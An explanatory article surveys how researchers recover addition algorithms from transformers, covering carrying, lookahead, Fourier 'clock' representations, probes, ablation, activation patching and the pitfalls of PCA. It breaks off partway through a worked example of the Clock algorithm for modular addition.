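# How arithmetic algorithms are recovered from a transformer's hidden states and from its tokens

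## What counts as recovering an addition algorithm

A language model that completes "147 + 255 =" with 402 has added two numbers, although no programmer gave it a procedure for addition. Training adjusted the model's numerical weights until its outputs fitted the data, and whatever method the model uses lies in those weights. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out such methods by examining a network's internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural study, which considers only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers have tried both approaches on addition.

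Addition suits this research because people already know several ways to do it. Darade and Thorat note in *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) that every arithmetic problem has a known correct answer, and that researchers can write down the candidate procedures beforehand, which is rarely possible for a question about language. A model also can't realistically memorise the answers, since five-digit addition has 10 billion distinct questions, according to *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026). Most of the work concerns small transformers trained only on arithmetic, or open models of up to about 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), so its results may not hold for the largest current systems.

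### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The transformer is the network design behind most modern language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens and predicts the tokens that follow, one at a time. How a number is split into tokens depends on the model. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B split 147 into 1, 4 and 7, while Llama-3-8B keeps it as one token.

The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Some small models trained on addition use 128 numbers per vector, while a typical 7-billion-parameter model uses thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Each layer changes the vectors through an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the other positions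 available to it and brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. An attention block consists of several heads, which do this in parallel. The MLP block applies a nonlinear transformation to each position separately, and its individual units are called neurons.

Both blocks add their output to the vector that is already there. With a for the attention output and m for the MLP output, the hidden state after layer l is

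h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l).

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can easily remove or replace one block's contribution and then run the rest of the computation. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

### Why the first digit is the hard one

People add on paper from right to left. A model that outputs one digit per token works from left to right, so it must write the leading digit before any of the digits it may depend on. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) illustrates this conflict with 147 + 255.

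Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Let tᵢ be the column sum (the sum of the digits in column i, which *The Shape of Addition* (2026) calls the raw sum) and cᵢ the carry-in, with c₀ = 0. The schoolbook rule is then

sᵢ = (tᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10, and cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊(tᵢ + cᵢ) / 10⌋,

where sᵢ is the answer digit, "mod 10" keeps the remainder after division by 10, and the brackets round down.

| Column | Digits | Column sum | Carry-in | Total | Answer digit | Carry passed on |
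|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units (0) | 7 + 5 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens (1) | 4 + 5 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds (2) | 1 + 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

To answer 147 + 255 = 402, the model has to write the 4 first, and 4 is right only because 7 + 5 exceeds 9 two columns away. If the second number were 252, the answer would be 399, while 253 would make it 400. The tens digits sum to 9, so they produce a carry only if they receive one from the ones column. A carry that passes through such a column is called a cascading carry.

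The difficulty remains with larger tokens. Llama-3-8B outputs 402 as a single token, so it doesn't output the 4 before the 0, but it must compute all three digits at once, with the correct carries, in its hidden states before it outputs anything.

There is an exact left-to-right method for adding two numbers. The carry into a column is 1 if and only if the nearest column to its right whose digits do not sum to 9 has a sum of 10 or more. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9 and the ones digits sum to 12, so the carry into the hundreds column is 1. The search must continue past every consecutive column that sums to 9.

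### Four ways to add

Schoolbook carrying is the obvious candidate. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, breaks it into four steps: add the digits in each column, determine which sums reach 10, determine where a carried one has to go, and add it there. A transformer can do each step for all columns in parallel, so "schoolbook" refers to the quantities involved and how they depend on one another, not to working from right to left. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* divides addition similarly, with separate subtasks for detecting that a carry arises, using a carry, and using a carry while passing a further one on. The tens column of 147 + 255 requires the last of these.

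One-digit lookahead takes less computation because it estimates the carry-in from the next column alone. For 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13. The total is 13 or 14 depending on the carry from the units, and the carry into the hundreds is 1 either way, so the rule gets the leading 4 right. For 147 + 255, the total is 9 or 10, so the carry into the hundreds could be 0 or 1 and has to be guessed. Baeumel and colleagues propose that their three models use this rule, and test it against the models' errors. Only ten of the hundred possible digit pairs sum to 9, so on random digits a guess is needed one time in ten. Half of those guesses are wrong, so the rule gets about 95 percent of leading digits right.

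A model could also add without carrying. On a dial with ten marks, 47 points to mark 7 and 55 to mark 5. Adding the two angles gives twelve tenths of a turn, which is mark 2, the last digit of 102. A dial with a hundred marks turns by 47 hundredths and then by 55, and stops at mark 2, which gives the last two digits, 02. The tens digit needs no carry because this dial doesn't split the number into columns. Neither dial distinguishes 2 from 102, so something else must supply the rough size of the answer. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found such dials, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, in the hidden states of three open models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B), along with a component that grows linearly with the number. They argue that the models add by combining the angles, a method known as the Clock algorithm.

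The fourth candidate is hardly a procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found many single neurons in four open models that respond to simple numerical patterns. Their running example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in Llama-3-8B becomes active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the tokens in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as a first number within a certain range. Each neuron slightly raises the logits of many possible answers, and the model outputs 158 because these increases add up there. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5 percent, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each operation. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

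These last two studies both examine GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B and reach different conclusions. The conclusions may conflict less than they seem to, because a neuron that becomes active whenever the answer ends in 2 could count as a partial rule or as a piece of a ten-mark dial. The four candidates also do not all describe the same aspect of a computation. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, cite the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the function a system computes, the algorithm it uses and the machinery that carries the algorithm out. Schoolbook carrying specifies which intermediate quantities exist, while dials specify how a quantity is encoded and combined. A model could therefore add the digits within each column by angles and still carry between columns, or estimate the carry by one-digit lookahead.

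Transformers may not all use the same addition algorithm. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained on multiplication builds an explicit representation of the carry-in when the text format is suitable. The paper suggests that large pretrained models have often been found to rely on heuristics because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

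### Four claims of rising strength

Announcing that a model "carries the one" can mean at least four things:

1. The model computes the right function over some range of inputs.
2. A researcher can read the carry from the model's hidden states.
3. The model uses that carry to produce its answer.
4. The model follows a particular sequence of steps, in which the carry has its proper place.

Each claim needs evidence that the one before it does not supply. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this argument in general terms in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The first rung is finding that A goes together with B, the second is finding that changing A changes B, and the third is knowing what would have happened on the same input had A been different. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a conclusion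 on a higher one, and they find this mistake regularly in interpretability papers.

Token-level evidence, meaning the inputs and outputs alone, can support the claim that a model computes the right function, as long as the range is stated. Kruthoff's two-layer models reached perfect accuracy on three-digit sums, but models that he trained on three-digit sums, with room for longer numbers, got only 10 to 15 percent of six-digit sums right. Accuracy is also weak evidence of method. A score of 95 percent on leading digits is consistent with both one-digit lookahead and a schoolbook method with occasional slips, unless one checks which sums go wrong. No test of outputs can distinguish methods that give the same digits for every pair of numbers, such as the right-to-left recursion and the search past the nines.

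To find out whether a quantity can be read from hidden states, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier or regression, to predict it from those states and then test the probe on examples it has not seen. High accuracy means that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but it may be there only because the inputs are. Suppose a hidden state stores only the digits 7 and 5, each as a distance along its own direction. A linear classifier can detect that this column produces a carry by adding the two distances with equal weight and checking whether the total reaches 10, even if the model never computed the carry. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes and comparison with control tasks, in which the labels are random, and they treat a successful probe as a source of hypotheses about the model, not as a test of them.

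To support the claim that a model uses a quantity, researchers have to interfere with the computation, usually by ablation or activation patching. Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with a constant such as its average, to see what the model can no longer do. When Kruthoff ablated the last MLP block of a two-layer model, it still got nearly all sums without carries right, but digits that should have included a carried one were usually one too low. Activation patching copies all or part of a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on "226 − 68 =" with one component's activity taken from "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the output moved from the first answer towards the second. Ablation can put a network in a state that never occurs in normal operation. Patching is less likely to do this because the inserted values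 come from a real run, and it also lets researchers predict which specific answer the model should change to.

Darade and Thorat's experiment shows how large the gap can be between what a probe can read from a model's hidden states and what the model uses. They trained 10-layer transformers from scratch to take a number N, a base B and a position D, and return the digit at position D when N is written in base B. For N = 255 and B = 16, the digit at position 0 is 15. The textbook formula is ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B, which suggests four stages: raise B to the power D, divide N by the result, round down, and take the remainder mod B. The models got 99.83 percent of held-out problems right, and linear probes found the intermediate quantities where one might expect them. At the token for D, a probe predicted the quotient N / Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing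 the average. A regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.50. One warning sign was that probes also recovered the intermediate quantities fairly well from untrained networks.

They then patched what the output positions read from the token for D. If the outputs were reading the quotient there, values from a run with a different N should have changed the answer. They never did, and neither did values from a run with a different B. Values from a run with a different D switched the answer to the other run's in 99.84 percent of cases. So the hidden state at that token contains the quotient, but the output positions read only the requested position from it. This result covers only that one route, but a broader search for the connections the model needs also found that N, B and D are carried mostly separately and combined only late, which is not what the staged formula suggests.

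The evidence for carries in a larger model is less clear. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. Probes recovered carries from its hidden states. Dalton then paired problems with opposite carry-ins at one column, chosen so that swapping the carry should change only that column's digit. One method learned which part of the hidden state to swap. On 64 test pairs, it produced the predicted answer once in an early checkpoint and eight times in the final one. Direct activation patching, in its main configuration, never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts. These results do not prove that the model doesn't use the carry. The swap may have been in the wrong place, the model may spread the carry over many positions,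 or it may compute something other than a carry. The probe results alone are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

A successful swap shows that one quantity matters, but not that the model follows a particular sequence of steps. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that a component can matter to behaviour, be decodable with a probe and have the effect of its ablation reversed without this establishing its role, which requires interventions matched to that role. For schoolbook carrying, one matched test would be to change the carry into the tens column of 147 + 255 from 1 to 0. The tens digit should then change from 0 to 9, the carry into the hundreds column should become 0, and the hundreds digit should drop from 4 to 3. The units digit should stay at 2, so the model should write 392. Reaching the predicted answers through these intermediate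 changes, across many problems, would be strong evidence for the whole sequence, because changing the carry into the tens column should not affect the hundreds digit in a model that computes each answer digit separately.

Dalton finds no published work on pretrained language models that has passed this kind of test by identifying a representation whose manipulation changes the answer digit correctly, updates the resulting carry and leaves the rest alone. Dalton also knows of no study that has established a conventional algorithm, meaning an explicitly specified procedure, in a reasoning model. The case for particular algorithms is considerably stronger in much smaller networks.

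The underlying question is identifiability, meaning whether the available evidence fits only one explanation. Joshi and colleagues define it relative to the tests at hand. Explanations that no available test can separate form a class, and the evidence can at best narrow the possibilities to that class. With outputs alone, every correct method of addition falls into the same class. Interventions can divide the class further, but only if someone has thought of an intervention under which two methods would produce different results.

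### Principal components, and how little room a carry needs

Many of the pictures in this literature come from principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces hidden states from hundreds or thousands of coordinates to few enough to plot. PCA needs no labels, so researchers often use it before they know what to look for. Here its input is n hidden states h₁, …, hₙ from the same layer and token position, one for each problem.

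1. Centre them: subtract their mean, so that xⱼ = hⱼ − h̄.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σ xⱼxⱼᵀ. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v that C only stretches: Cvₖ = λₖvₖ. Sort them so that λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … These directions are the principal components, and they are perpendicular to one another.
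4. The number λₖ is the variance of the data along vₖ, and λₖ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) is that component's share of the total variance.

In a typical plot, each problem is a point at its coordinates along v₁ and v₂, coloured by a quantity such as the answer digit. If the colours separate, the hidden states vary with that quantity. The quantity may still be present and important if the colours do not separate, as a small example shows.

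Suppose that a hidden state encodes just two things, the column sum t and the carry-in c, at equal scale and along perpendicular directions u and w of length 1: h = t·u + c·w. A random digit from 0 to 9 has variance (10² − 1)/12 = 8.25, so the sum of two has variance 16.5. The carry-in is 0 or 1 with nearly equal probability and has variance of about 0.25. It comes from other columns and is therefore independent of t, which gives

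C = 16.5 uuᵀ + 0.25 wwᵀ.

The first principal component is u, which accounts for 16.5 / 16.75, or 98.5 percent, of the variance. The carry accounts for the remaining 1.5 percent, but the answer digit is (t + c) mod 10, so flipping the carry always changes it. Keeping only the first component and assuming no carry would explain 98.5 percent of the variance but get nearly half of the digits wrong. A linear probe, however, would read the carry from this hidden state without error.

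Real hidden states also contain unrelated directions, and any with a variance above 0.25 would push the carry further down the list. A model with thousands of coordinates has room for many such directions. The carry's share of the variance also depends on the encoding. Because variance grows with the square of scale, the carry would become the leading component only if the model wrote it at more than eight times the scale of the column sum. If the model instead placed the column sum on a ten-mark dial of radius 1 and left the carry unchanged, the dial would have a total variance of 1 and the carry's share would rise from 1.5 to 20 percent. The answer digit would still depend on the carry exactly as before.

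Trained networks show the same kind of imbalance. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small multilayer perceptron that learned to classify its inputs by two independent features, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network generalised perfectly on both, and both fed into the output in the same way. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 percent. The first few principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and little organisation by the hard one. The gap was partly due to the order of learning, and it narrowed when the network was trained on the hard feature first. This network did no arithmetic, but the parallel with addition is fairly close, because a column sum is a linear function of the digits, while a carry depends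 on a threshold and a cascading carry depends on several.

Barez and colleagues point out another limitation of PCA, which is that its components must be perpendicular, while a model's own directions need not be. If u and w in the example were not perpendicular, the second component would be only the part of the carry's direction that is perpendicular to the first component, and that part would have less than 1.5 percent of the variance.

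## Principal components in small transformers trained on addition

The two-layer models that Kruthoff trained on three-digit sums provide the clearest early example of reading an addition method from principal components. The data set contains all 500,500 pairs of numbers whose sum is below 1,000, and each digit is one token. Three equals signs follow the two numbers, and the model outputs the hundreds, tens and units digits at those three positions. The main models are encoder-only, so every position can attend to every other and all three digits come out at once. This avoids the problem language models face of having to produce the hundreds digit first.

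Each model has two attention heads per layer and 128 numbers per vector. Kruthoff trained six of them from different random starting weights on 30 percent of the problems, and all six reached perfect accuracy. Kruthoff then sorted the problems into five classes by where carries occur:

- no column reaches 10;
- only the tens column does;
- only the units column does, and the tens digits sum to less than 9;
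- both the tens and the units columns do;
- the units column reaches 10 and the tens digits sum to exactly 9.

The last class contains the cascading carries, such as 147 + 255.

### What separated after each block

Kruthoff ran PCA on 20,000 random problems after every attention block and every MLP block, one token position at a time, and plotted the first two components.

In layer one, at the positions of the input digits, the first principal component separated column sums below 10 from sums of 10 or more. After that layer's MLP block, the groups were tighter, and at the tens and units positions the second component also separated out the columns that sum to exactly 9, which a network must treat differently somewhere to carry correctly.

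The attention block of layer two brings information from the input digits to the answer positions. At this block, the first component separated problems with a carry into the answer digit from those without one, and the second component put the digits in rough order. The plot for the units digit, which never receives a carry, looked much as it had in layer one.

Problems with cascading carries are the most informative points in these plots, because the tens column alone does not determine whether the hundreds digit needs a carried one. At the hundreds position, these problems still fell on the same side as the others that need one. The hidden states therefore separate by the true carry-in, which a model using one-digit lookahead would not have.

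After the last MLP block, the points grouped roughly by answer digit and no longer separated into the five classes. The order of these separations matches Kruthoff's four steps of schoolbook carrying.

One-layer models trained on the same data never reached perfect accuracy. Their hidden states separated by whether a column sum reaches 10, but never by whether a carried 1 must be added to a digit. PCA therefore does not find this second separation in every network that reads digits.

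### Testing the plots by ablation

Kruthoff tested this reading by setting the output of one component at a time to zero and scoring each class of problem separately. The last MLP block and a single attention head in layer two, which Kruthoff calls the decision head, stood out. The table gives the percentage of digits that were still right, averaged over the six runs. An asterisk marks the digits that need a carried one.

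| Class | Example | Hundreds, without decision head | Tens, without decision head | Hundreds, without last MLP | Tens, without last MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carries | 123 + 456 | 52 | 31 | 90 | 95 |
| Tens column carries | 162 + 253 | 100* | 49 | 14* | 99 |
| Units column carries | 127 + 215 | 58 | 100* | 89 | 10* |
| Both carry | 167 + 255 | 100* | 100* | 14* | 1* |
| Units carry passes through a 9 | 147 + 255 | 100* | 100* | 12* | 0* |

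Without the last MLP block, the model got at most 14 percent of the digits marked with an asterisk right. Adding one to its output corrected 86 to 100 percent of them. When the decision head was removed instead, every digit that needed a carried one stayed right, but accuracy on the other digits fell to between 31 and 58 percent, and the wrong ones were one too high. Accuracy on these other digits varied a lot from run to run.

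The errors have the predicted size and occur in the predicted columns, which general damage to the network would be unlikely to produce. Kruthoff also found that about 86 of the 128 neurons in one model's last MLP were more active on problems with carries. Zeroing only those neurons left every digit without a carry correct and made every digit with a carry exactly one too low.

When Kruthoff removed the decision head and repeated the PCA, the classes no longer separated, and the model lost its ability to decide about the carry. At the tens position, problems in which only the tens column carries now overlapped with problems in which both columns carry, although only the latter need a carried one in the tens digit. Removing the other head in the layer changed the details of the plot but left the classes separated.

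### What the first two components missed

In some cases neither of the first two components corresponded to the carry, and Kruthoff had to look at later ones to find it. In one model, at the tens position after the attention block of layer two, the first two components arranged the problems without a carry in a pentagon. Each corner held two answer digits that differ by 5, such as 0 and 5 or 1 and 6. Problems that need a carried 1 also formed a pentagon, but turned by one corner, so a single corner could hold different answer digits depending on the carry. Only the third component showed which pentagon a problem belonged to, so the usual plot of the first two could have been misleading.

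A plot of two components would have shown a clear pattern in the digits and no sign of the carry. Nonlinear projections can reveal some of what such plots hide. In *The Shape of Addition*, one shows groups by carry-in within the cluster for each answer digit. A researcher can also search the later components for one that matches the carry, but the more components they compare with a label, the closer the search comes to training a probe, and the less it matters that the components were computed without labels.

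The other caveat is that models trained only on three-digit sums got few six-digit sums right. In one of these models, accuracy on six-digit sums fell from about 20 percent halfway through training to 2 percent at the end. Kruthoff then added 100 six-digit sums to the roughly 150,000 three-digit ones in the training set, and a model trained on this mixture reached 93 percent on six-digit sums.

PCA on the mixture-trained model showed the familiar order, with column sums separating in layer one and carries in layer two, but ablation gave a different result. Removing the last MLP block lowered accuracy on almost everything except the carry sums in the three highest columns, so this block no longer added the carried one. Kruthoff found signs that this step was spread across the network, partly in an attention head of layer one. Two models can therefore produce similar PCA plots while using different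 components to add the carried one.

Other variants differed less. When Kruthoff widened the MLP blocks to 1,024 neurons, removing the whole last block lowered accuracy on all kinds of sums in most runs, and isolating the carrying required selecting about 650 neurons. Small decoder-only models, which output the answer from left to right as language models do, gave similar but less clear plots. Without the last MLP block, about 70 percent of their digits after a single carry were one too low.

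Kruthoff also looked for the same pattern in three fine-tuned language models with 7 billion parameters. Llemma, a model trained for mathematics, got 87 percent of 1,000 four-digit sums right, and removing two of its attention heads cut this to 30 percent. From about layer 15, its hidden states separated by whether column sums reach 10, and in later layers by whether a digit needs a carried 1 added to it. Kruthoff did not intervene on the carry itself in these models and calls the evidence suggestive.

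### Carries that cross several columns

Correct answers to three-digit sums below 1,000 don't show whether a model has learned a general method for carrying. In these sums, a carry into the hundreds column can pass through at most one column whose digits add up to 9, so a model that checks exactly two columns gets the same answers as a model with a general method.

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a model that has the limited rule. It is a one-layer transformer with three attention heads that answers five-digit sums from left to right. They worked out its method without PCA. They first listed what any correct method has to establish about a column: the last digit of its sum, whether the sum reaches 10, and whether it is exactly 9. They then looked for these sub-tasks in the attention patterns, the training curves for each digit and the effects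 of ablation.

For the thousands digit, the three heads read three neighbouring columns. One head gives the last digit of the thousands column's sum. Another determines whether the hundreds column sums to less than 9, exactly 9, or at least 10, and the third detects whether the tens column sums to at least 10. Ablating the head that reads the thousands column raised the loss (the training measure of error) on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP block looks up the answer among the 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 combinations of these results, but they did not test this.

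On this account, the model should get 45 + 55 = 100 right, where the carry passes through one column whose digits sum to 9. It should fail on 445 + 555 = 1000, because the thousands digit depends on a carry that starts three columns away. Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis and then confirmed it by experiment.

The error rate also fits. If the model used the rule for every answer digit, it would get about 1.35 percent of uniformly random five-digit sums wrong. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025) reports 12,621 failures per million, or 1.26 percent, for a one-layer model of the same shape. The comparison is rough because the paper's test questions may not have been uniformly random.

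A second layer removed nearly all of these failures. Quirke and colleagues studied 44 models trained on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits, and made long cascades more common in the training data. Of the 15 two-layer models trained only on addition, 13 failed on fewer than 10 sums per million. The other two, a 14-digit model and a 15-digit model, failed on 199 and 10 per million respectively.

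According to Quirke and colleagues, these models classify each column into one of three states. A sum of 8 or less never produces a carry, a sum of 10 or more always does, and a sum of 9 does so only if a carry arrives. The model then resolves the 9s from right to left. With tᵢ for the column sum and cᵢ for the carry-in, as before, the rule is

cᵢ₊₁ = 1 if tᵢ ≥ 10, or if tᵢ = 9 and cᵢ = 1; otherwise cᵢ₊₁ = 0.

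This method gives the same carries as the schoolbook formula but needs only the three-way state of each column. A separate sub-task finds the last digit of each column sum, and the model adds the carry to that digit. Some models also contain a simpler sub-task that only checks whether a column reaches 10, which the three-way state makes redundant.

A left-to-right model can finish this calculation before its first answer digit because the question also arrives one token at a time. In the five-digit model that Quirke and colleagues mapped in detail, the steps are:

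1. At the hundreds digit of the second number, the model classifies the hundreds column.
2. At the tens digit, it classifies the tens column.
3. At the units digit, it classifies the units column and uses the result to resolve the tens column.
4. At the equals sign, it classifies the two highest columns, combines all the states and outputs the first digit of the answer.

In 44444 + 55556, the units column sums to 10 and each of the other four columns sums to 9. The carry from the units therefore passes through all four and becomes the leading 1 of the answer, 100000.

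Quirke and colleagues used ablation to link these steps to 36 places in the network, each an attention head or MLP block at one token position. They replaced each one's output with its average and recorded which answer digits went wrong and how long a cascade had to be before the model failed the question. They also used activation patching on attention heads and found effects consistent with the role they had assigned to each head. For example, activity at the units digit of the second number supplied a carry that affected the four highest answer digits.

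These experiments also ruled out two plausible alternatives that the model's outputs alone could not have excluded. The model goes on calculating digit sums after the equals sign, which rules out a design that stores each column sum in full, as a number from 0 to 18, and has every answer digit ready at the equals sign. Patching showed that when the model reaches the hundreds digit of the answer, it recalculates the tens carry from the two tens digits instead of simply reusing the carry it worked out earlier. It uses the earlier carry only when the two results differ, which happens when the tens digits sum to 9.

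The claim that all 15 two-layer addition models share one algorithm has weaker support. The evidence is an automated search for places in each network whose attention, ablation effects and principal components match a predefined sub-task. The search can't find sub-tasks that nobody has defined. The 14-digit model passed despite its 199 failures per million, so having all the sub-tasks does not guarantee that a model always adds correctly.

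### Clusters as a check on a hypothesis

Quirke and colleagues used PCA less than Kruthoff did, applying it mainly to attention heads that they hypothesized would have two or three distinct output states. For several heads, the points formed three clusters, which matched column sums of 8 or less, exactly 9, and 10 or more. Kruthoff's layer-one plots had shown the same division in encoder-only models.

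For two heads of the five-digit model, it was unclear from the plots whether there were two states or three, and Quirke and colleagues note that their algorithm would work either way with small changes. Both heads attend to the units digits. Two states are enough there because no carry enters the units column, so a sum of 9 has the same effect as a sum of 8. The lack of a clear third cluster may therefore reflect the task rather than a weakness of PCA. The plots also covered only the heads, so they don't show how much of the classification the following MLP block completes.

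PCA on addition questions alone would show only the variation that addition causes, so it can miss a head's other functions. Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of an addition model into a larger network and trained it on both addition and subtraction. In one such network, 48 of the copied places remained in use. Of these, 42 contributed to addition and 40 to subtraction with a positive answer, so many did both.

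### Larger carries and matched examples

When a model adds two numbers, the carry is always 0 or 1, so an experiment that switches it can't easily distinguish a stored quantity from a yes-or-no signal. Multiplication provides a harder test. The schoolbook formulas for the answer digit and the carry stay the same, but each column sums products of digits, so the carry-in can be much larger. It reached 30 in the data that *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* used.

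The transformers in that study had six layers and 4.8 million parameters, and were trained to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. The best model with a space token between digits got 89 percent of products right, compared with 1 percent for a model without spaces. The model predicts each answer digit from the space just before it. Because that space contains no digit, it is a convenient place to look for a carry.

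The researchers counted how many answer columns of each problem receive a non-zero carry, from 0 to 7, and fitted a separate PCA to each group. In a single PCA of all the problems, larger sources of variation could hide the carry. The group with no carries provides a baseline, because every carry-in there is 0 and any spread must have another cause. The hidden states at each space formed a short arc in that group and a nearly closed ring in the group with seven carries. A diffusion map, a nonlinear projection, showed that after the fourth of the six layers, the position around the ring for the thousands column followed the size of the carry-in.

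The plots change from an arc to a ring as carries become more frequent because problems with more carries contain more distinct carry values, and so cover more of the same ring. According to the study, this is not evidence that the encoding itself changes. Each group also has its own PCA, so the axes differ between plots, and a point's coordinates can't be compared directly across them.

The ring shows that the hidden state varies with the carry, and the researchers used activation patching to test whether the model uses this variation. Suppose the thousands column has a column sum of 47 and a carry-in of 10, so the total is 57 and the answer digit is 7. Copying in a hidden state from a problem with a carry-in of 5 should change the total to 52 and the digit to 2. But if the other problem has a column sum of 63, its total is 68, and the patched model might output 8. That would count as a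 failure even if the copied state contained the right carry.

The researchers therefore paired each problem with one that had a different carry-in and the closest available column sum. The two sums were identical in 90 to 96 percent of cases. In one comparison on the ten-thousands column, copying in the average hidden state of an unmatched group produced the predicted digit only about 10 percent of the time, while copying in the states of individual matched examples produced it 85 to 95 percent of the time. This shows how much the measurement depends on matching, but it gives little evidence of where the carry is, because the researchers patched every layer, and replacing the state after the last layer necessarily replaces the answer.

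Patching one earlier layer and letting the remaining layers run normally gave more informative results. For the thousands column, swapping the hidden state at the space before the digit produced the predicted digit in 46 percent of cases after the third layer, 67 percent after the fourth and 84 percent after the fifth. The researchers then varied the difference between the two carries, and the digit shifted by the predicted amount in 95 to 100 percent of cases. The hidden state therefore determines the size of the change and doesn't only signal that some carry exists.

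In the ten-thousands column, the hidden states at the space before the digit also formed a clear ring, but patching them had no effect through the fourth layer. The plot alone again did not show where patching would work. After the third and fourth layers, swaps worked instead at the space before the next digit to the left, in 36 to 39 percent of cases. Calculating that digit requires the same carry, which appears to reach the ten-thousands position only later.

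When both column sums are 47, patching can't show whether the hidden state contains the carry, 5, or the total, 52, because both lead to the digit 2. Pairs with column sums that end in different digits could separate the two. If the copied state came from a problem with a column sum of 49 and a carry-in of 5, the patched model should output 2 if that state supplies only the carry (47 + 5 = 52) and 4 if it supplies the total (49 + 5 = 54).

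## Modular addition: two algorithms behind the same circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. The schoolbook formula for an answer digit, (tᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10, is modular addition with p = 10. Clock time uses a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

A network that learns only modular addition has no columns or carries to handle, because each number is a single token. There are only 3,481 possible input pairs for p = 59 and 12,769 for p = 113. Researchers can therefore focus on how the network combines two numbers into a third. Most of the evidence comes from networks with one to four layers, and large pretrained models may work differently. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, reports that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months by adding in base 10 and then reducing the sum modulo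 the period.

### Why numbers end up on circles

These networks usually store one vector, called an embedding, for each of the p numbers, and training sets its values. After training, the embeddings often contain Fourier features, which are pairs of directions in which the number n appears as

(cos(wn), sin(wn)), with w = 2πk/p.

The whole number k is the frequency, and the period is T = p/k. With k = 1, the numbers go around the circle in order. With p = 59 and k = 17, each number is 17 places further around than the one before it, but all 59 still occupy different places.

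PCA on the embeddings can reveal such a circle. The cosine and sine directions have equal variance, so they tend to be neighbouring principal components, and a plot of the two shows a ring. If two circles have the same radius, however, four components have equal variance and PCA may mix the two circles. A Fourier transform avoids this problem because it treats each embedding coordinate as a function of n and measures the strength of each frequency.

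Circles suit the task because raising one input by 1 always moves the answer on by one place, with 0 following p − 1. Shifting a wave changes where its peaks fall but not its frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao et al., 2026) showed that in two-layer networks the leading part of the training signal consists of such shifts, so each frequency develops almost independently of the others. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) analysed how a single neuron then settles on one frequency. The frequencies compete, and the one with the best combination of initial strength and alignment between the neuron's input and output weights comes to dominate.

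Circles do not always appear. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) describes a case in which training a single neuron does not lead to a single frequency. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many transformers with p = 59 and found nearly pure waves in the leading principal components of only 34 percent of the one-layer models and between 6 and 12 percent of the models with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the methods of those models for later work.

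### The Clock algorithm

The Clock algorithm adds angles, but the embeddings contain coordinates, so the network has to use the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

With p = 12 and k = 1, adjacent marks on the dial are 30 degrees apart. The right answer to 7 + 8 is 3.

1. Embed the numbers. The 7 lies at 210 degrees, or (−0.87, −0.50), and the 8 at 240 degrees, or (−0.50, −0.87).
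2. Combine them. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) lies at 90 degrees, which is the mark for 3.
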